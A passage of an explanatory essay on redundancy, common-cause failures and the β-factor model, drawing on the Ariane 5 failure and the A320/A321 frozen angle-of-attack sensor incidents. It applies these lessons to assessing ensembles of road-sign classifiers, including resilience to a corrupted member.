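Engineers had simulated the complete flight many times, including equipment failures, but they used software models in place of the two inertial units. Such a test can show that the system copes when one unit fails, but not that the real units will fail one at a time. Lions concluded that a ground test of the real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

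### Perpignan: two sensors that agreed

An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. The aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers have protections that limit it. In November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, while its crew was checking those protections, killing all seven people on board. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight.

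Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the sensors' external vanes were heated but their interiors were not. Both sensors jammed at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. Their readings stayed there as the aircraft slowed toward a stall, so the protections never came on. The crew kept slowing down because they were waiting for the protections to activate.

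The ice was only part of the cause. The crew had no training for such test flights and improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specified 14,000. But the blocked sensors had disabled the protection the crew was relying on, and the crew had no warning of the blockage.

In the findings Albright reproduces, the investigators infer that sensor 3 still worked, since the stall warning sounded at close to the correct angle. It is less clear whether the other two sensors had outvoted it. A contributor to the forum thread *Airbus crash/training flight* quotes the accident report as saying that a voting mechanism can reject a source that differs from the other two, and that the pilots can't see this vote. This describes the system's design, but the findings don't include a rejection of sensor 3 on this flight.

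One cross-check did detect the fault. The aircraft calculated its weight both from the angle of attack and from its take-off weight minus the fuel it had burned. The frozen sensors made the two results diverge, and a cockpit display showed the crew a message to check the weight. Nobody noticed the message, and it didn't mention the sensors. Still, comparing the sensors with a different kind of measurement had revealed a fault that comparing them with each other could not.

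### The healthy sensor loses the vote

A similar incident in 2014 shows how the computers treat a third sensor. An A321, a longer version of the same aircraft, had left Bilbao with 109 people on board when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. This time the protection came on when it should not have, because the angle that triggers it falls as the aircraft flies faster and had reached 4.2 degrees, below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. BFU (2015), the German accident investigation bureau, reports that the crew regained level flight but had to keep pulling back on the stick.

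About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that was working. They compare each sensor's value with the average of all three and reject any value that is too far from it. Suppose two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, which is 1 degree from each stuck sensor and 2 degrees from the working one. When two sensors agree exactly, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are. If the gap widens gradually, the computers will therefore reject the working sensor first.

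As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers use only those two in later calculations. If the A320 at Perpignan worked the same way, its third sensor could not have triggered the protections even if the computers never rejected it.

Technicians on the ground were misled too. They first suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off unit 3, which processed the data from the healthy sensor. The crew tried this and nothing changed. The technicians then looked at the readings and realised that the first two sensors might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the system dropped the protection and the aircraft handled normally again. The disagreement between the healthy sensor and the other two had been visible in the data all along, but it was natural to suspect the one sensor that differed.

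The A321 had seven flight-control computers of three kinds, but extra computers can't correct a measurement that is wrong when it reaches them. All three sensors also had the same part number. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), an order from the European aviation regulator, addressed the problem by requiring sensor replacements across the A320 family.

The equivalent in a car's ensemble would be two models derived from the same faulty base model outvoting the healthy third, which would then appear to be the faulty one.

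### The β-factor model

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared failures with the β-factor model. It divides each channel's failure probability q into two parts. A share β comes from causes that make all the channels fail at once, and the remainder affects each channel independently. With three channels and a two-out-of-three vote, the probability of failure is approximately

βq + 3((1 − β)q)²

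If q is 10⁻³, or one failure in 1,000 inputs, and β is 5%, the shared term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent term is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Shared causes then account for about 95% of the remaining failures. Adding members can reduce only the independent term. The table gives the expected number of failures per million inputs for a majority vote.

| Members | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 5% | β = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
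| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 53 | 351 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 | 350 |
| 7 | below 0.0001 | 10 | 50 | 350 |

An ensemble can be at most 1/β times as reliable as one of its members, no matter how many vote. If β is 5%, the limit is 20 times, and three members already reach 19.

Shared causes matter less when the members are weak. If each member misclassifies 5% of inputs and β is again 5%, the shared term is 0.25% and the independent term is about 0.65%, so going from three members to five is still worthwhile. As the members improve, the independent term shrinks with q² while the shared term shrinks only with q, so the ensemble's error rate depends increasingly on β.

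The earlier argument for using five members to protect against a hostile one still holds under this model. With q at 10⁻³, β at 5% and one hostile member, a three-member vote fails about 1,950 times per million inputs, while a five-member vote fails about 55 times, slightly more often than a vote of three healthy members.

### What would β be for trained models?

For hardware, engineers can get a value for β from a checklist in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The checklist scores factors such as the physical separation of the channels, their diversity and the competence of the people who maintain them. The score corresponds to a β between 0.5% and 5% for processing units and between 1% and 10% for sensors. But the checklist covers random hardware failures, such as overheated components, which do not include a trained model's mistakes.

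The nearest equivalent of β for programs and models is the number of failures of a three-member vote divided by the number of failures of an average member. This ratio was about 6% for the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment and 34% for those written by AI agents. The three road-sign networks that Wen and colleagues studied shared 37% of their errors on average. If β is about 35%, a vote of any size is at most three times as reliable as one member.

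A single β is also a crude summary, because a model's errors depend on conditions. If β were 5% on clear days and 60% in fog, an average over a year's driving would hide the difference. β could be close to 100% for an image that an attacker designs to fool every member, or for one that triggers a backdoor in a base model that all the members share.

The assumption that a shared cause affects every channel can also be wrong. If some causes affect only two of three members, the vote still fails, and a β based on how often a given pair fails together will be too low for the ensemble. IEC 61508 therefore multiplies β by 1.5 for a two-out-of-three vote. The bound for overlapping errors gives a maximum factor of three, reached when no mistake is common to all three members.

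### Why can't testing settle the question?

A designer could try to avoid relying on β by testing the finished system. If the system fails with probability p on each test, the chance that it passes N tests without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs about 3/p tests with no failures, or about 3,000 tests for a probability of 10⁻³ and 30,000 for 10⁻⁴. Both are feasible for a road-sign classifier if someone can label the images.

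For systems that may fail only once in a billion hours, the same formula requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that models predicting future reliability from the rate at which testers find and remove faults don't avoid the need for excessive testing.

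Redundancy reduces the testing a system needs only if its programs can be shown to fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in about 32,000 hours will fail together once in a billion hours if their failures are independent, and testing each program for about 95,000 hours is possible. But the only direct evidence of independence is how often both programs fail at once. Confirming that this happens only once in a billion hours takes as long as testing the complete system.

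In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also reject the alternative of assuming independence. They consider the subjective arguments for it too weak to justify treating it as an axiom, and experiments on separately written programs had already contradicted it.

The argument applies to extremely low failure rates. Less demanding claims can be justified and may still be useful. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be meaningfully quantified in at least one case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where it can be, a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to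 reduce risk.

A designer can measure a moderate β and rule out a high one, but can't prove independence. To be 95% confident that one member shares less than 5% of its failures with another, the designer needs about 60 failures of the first member, none of which the second shares. If the first member fails once in 1,000 inputs, that takes about 60,000 labelled images. Showing that the two are practically independent, with an overlap near 0.1%, would take about 3,000 failures and three million images.

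Even these tests cover only the inputs the designer sampled and the members as they were when tested. They don't show whether an attacker could find an image that fools several members, or what happens after one member is corrupted.

### Pairing a complex channel with a very simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. They began with a practical problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim that it has no faults. Its probability of failing when needed had to be at most 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't rely on software.

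An emergency that is difficult for one channel may be difficult for the other, so if each has a failure probability of 10⁻³, multiplying the two to get 10⁻⁶ is unjustified. Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate how likely the simple channel is to contain any fault that could make it fail, rather than how often it fails. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect".

Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument then has three steps:

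1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is no higher than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B was either perfect or imperfect before the emergency began. Once pA is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A will fail in a randomly chosen emergency. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

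The system fails with probability at most pA × pB, where pA is the probability that channel A fails and pB is the probability that channel B is imperfect. If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 1%, the bound is 10⁻⁵. This bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

The second step avoids the problem of shared difficulty. Failures of A and B are related when both channels face the same emergency, but whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. However, the 10⁻⁵ no longer describes how often a particular system will fail. A system with a perfect B never fails because of a design fault, while one with an imperfect B could fail as often as A does.

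Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the two teams understood the hazards well or badly. If they understood them well, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If not, pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. Multiplying the averages gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the correct figure, the average of the two products, is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates from the assessor are enough for a cautious bound that accounts for this connection.

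This design also offers strong protection from a corrupted model. Suppose channel A is the whole ensemble of classifiers and an attacker has taken over every member. Then pA is 1, and the bound becomes pB, the probability that the simple channel has a fault. A majority vote can't offer similar protection once most of its members are corrupted. But the tampering must not reach B, so B needs its own processor, power supply and, ideally, sensor.

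It is hard to find a simple channel that can do the same job as a classifier. People use trained models to read road signs because nobody can write a short program that does it well. A simple channel can instead enforce a narrower rule, for example that the car may never exceed the limit on a stored map, whatever the classifiers output. This would keep the car from speeding if the classifiers misread a 20 sign as 70, provided that the map is right. It would not help if roadworks had lowered the limit to 20 and the map still had 70.

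A simple channel can also act when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such failures. They also extend it to aircraft in which a simple monitor checks a complex system and starts a recovery if it detects a violation of a safety rule.

### What do engineers do in practice?

Engineers rely on making redundant channels different and keeping them apart. Nuclear protection systems often use channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Airbus uses different designs for its flight-control software. Littlewood and Rushby report that the Airbus systems had apparently never suffered a critical failure where this diversity was in place, despite an enormous amount of flying.

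In a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, an A330 had a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from angle-of-attack data, and no second algorithm of different design checked the result. As with the frozen sensors, the weak point was in the data that reached the diverse computers. In a car, code that crops or brightens the camera image before passing it to every ensemble member would be the same kind of weak point.

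IEC 61508 gives limited credit for redundancy against design faults. It grades components by how rigorously their makers have avoided such faults, and each higher grade matches a failure target ten times stricter. Two sufficiently independent components of the same grade can together count as at most one grade higher. This tenfold credit is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 that comes from squaring a failure probability of 10⁻³.

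ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, lets a designer divide a strict requirement between two redundant elements that each meet a less strict one. For example, two elements at level B can together meet a requirement at level D, the strictest level. The designer first has to analyse dependent failures, including common-cause failures, where one cause disables both elements, and cascading failures, where one element's failure makes the other fail. Using the same software in both elements doesn't normally qualify for this division.

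For an ensemble, that analysis would have to cover everything the members share, including any way tampering can reach several of them at once. A memory fault that stops one member is a cascading failure if it also resets the processor that runs the others.

However, a good development process is only limited evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Rushby observe that engineers know little about how much even good development methods improve reliability on average, and generally nothing about how much they improve a particular system. An assessor who has confirmed that three teams worked separately still doesn't know how often the ensemble members they built fail together.

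### Guidance written for machine learning

The older standards assume that engineers can trace a program's behaviour to a specification, which they cannot do for a trained model. Newer documents address this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions and lists redundancy and diversity as possible measures, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned a technical specification, TS 22440, as its successor. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, adapts the approach of ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles.

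In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls for "learning assurance", a structured body of evidence about a model's data, training and performance. SAE's ARP6983, a joint project with the European body EUROCAE, covers the development process for aircraft products that contain trained models.

Most of this guidance concerns the quality of individual models. It helps ensemble designers because models that make fewer errors have fewer to share. But it doesn't replace the analysis of dependent failures. A designer could apply it to each of three models and still have three well-documented models that misread the same sign.

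### A supplier's multiplication, tested

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has argued that redundancy greatly reduces the amount of testing a self-driving car needs. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua considered three perception systems that use different sensors and decide by majority. They bounded the probability of a wrong majority by 3cp², where p is the probability that each system makes a dangerous mistake and c is a constant that allows for some dependence and equals 1 if the errors are independent. For a target error probability of 10⁻⁹, they concluded that about 100,000 examples would be enough to test each system, instead of a billion.

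The formula is correct, so the claim depends on c. If p = 10⁻⁵, c can be at most about 3.3 for the probability of a wrong majority to stay below 10⁻⁹. Two systems share a fraction c × p of their mistakes, so each pair may share no more than about one mistake in 30,000. If they shared 5% of their mistakes, the majority would be wrong with a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the target and at best 20 times lower than for a single system.

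Testing the systems separately provides no information about c. To confirm with 95% confidence that a pair shares fewer than one mistake in 30,000, a tester would need to collect about 90,000 mistakes by one system and find that the other shared none of them. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ mistakes per example, that takes about nine billion examples, three times as many as testing the combined system directly. Butler and Finelli described this circularity, in which avoiding the direct test depends on a claim that takes at least as much testing to confirm.

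Mobileye's approach has a sound engineering basis, since cameras and radar have different weaknesses and probably share far fewer mistakes than two models that use the same camera. But they could share one mistake in 100 or one in 30,000, and meeting the billion-example target requires the lower rate.

### What must a designer show an assessor?

The designer should first specify which outputs are dangerous and how often the ensemble may produce them. If the limit is one dangerous misreading in 10,000 signs, the most direct evidence is a test in which the complete ensemble reads about 30,000 representative, labelled signs without a dangerous misreading. This test needs no assumption about β, because the result already includes any shared mistakes.

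It covers only healthy members. To measure the effect of corruption, the designer can reuse the recorded votes from the same test. For each member in turn, a short program can replace that member's vote on each sign with the most harmful one and count how often the ensemble's result is wrong. If the three members of an ensemble each misread one sign in 1,000, the result will be wrong for about one sign in 500, which is twenty times the limit. The designer then needs more members, an independent monitor or a credible argument that nobody can corrupt a member.

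An assessor should ask for evidence on several other points too.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The members seldom fail together | Counts of shared errors, listed separately for fog, night, snow and damaged signs | A good average that hides one bad condition |
| No single act of tampering reaches a majority | Origin of every base model, dataset, label, processor and update | Two suppliers that used the same base model |
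| The voter handles bad input | Proof or complete testing, including invalid and missing votes | A test that used only well-formed votes |
| The fallback is safe | Trials in which the ensemble abstains for as long as a fault could last | A fallback that depends on the same camera |
| Somebody will notice a masked fault | A report that names the dissenting member and reaches a person who can act on it | A rule that always blames the minority |
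| A monitor can stop a corrupted ensemble | Formal specification, proof and separate hardware | A monitor that shares the ensemble's sensor or map |

The reasons behind each claim need the same scrutiny as the test results. The Ariane 5 engineers found seven variables that could cause the kind of error that led to the rocket's loss. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those three could not reach dangerous values. Several partners agreed to this, but the source code contained no justification, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find the assumption among so many documents. The Lions report recommended that reviewers from outside the project examine the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the checks had been done.

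The board also wanted engineers to treat software as faulty until the best available methods showed that it was correct. An assessor can likewise assume that ensemble members share their failures until the designer provides evidence that they don't. The designer needs new evidence whenever a member changes. For example, if a carmaker retrains one of three models on images from the suppliers of the other two, that model may become more accurate while its errors become more like those of the other models. The designer then has to count the shared errors again before the update reaches any cars.
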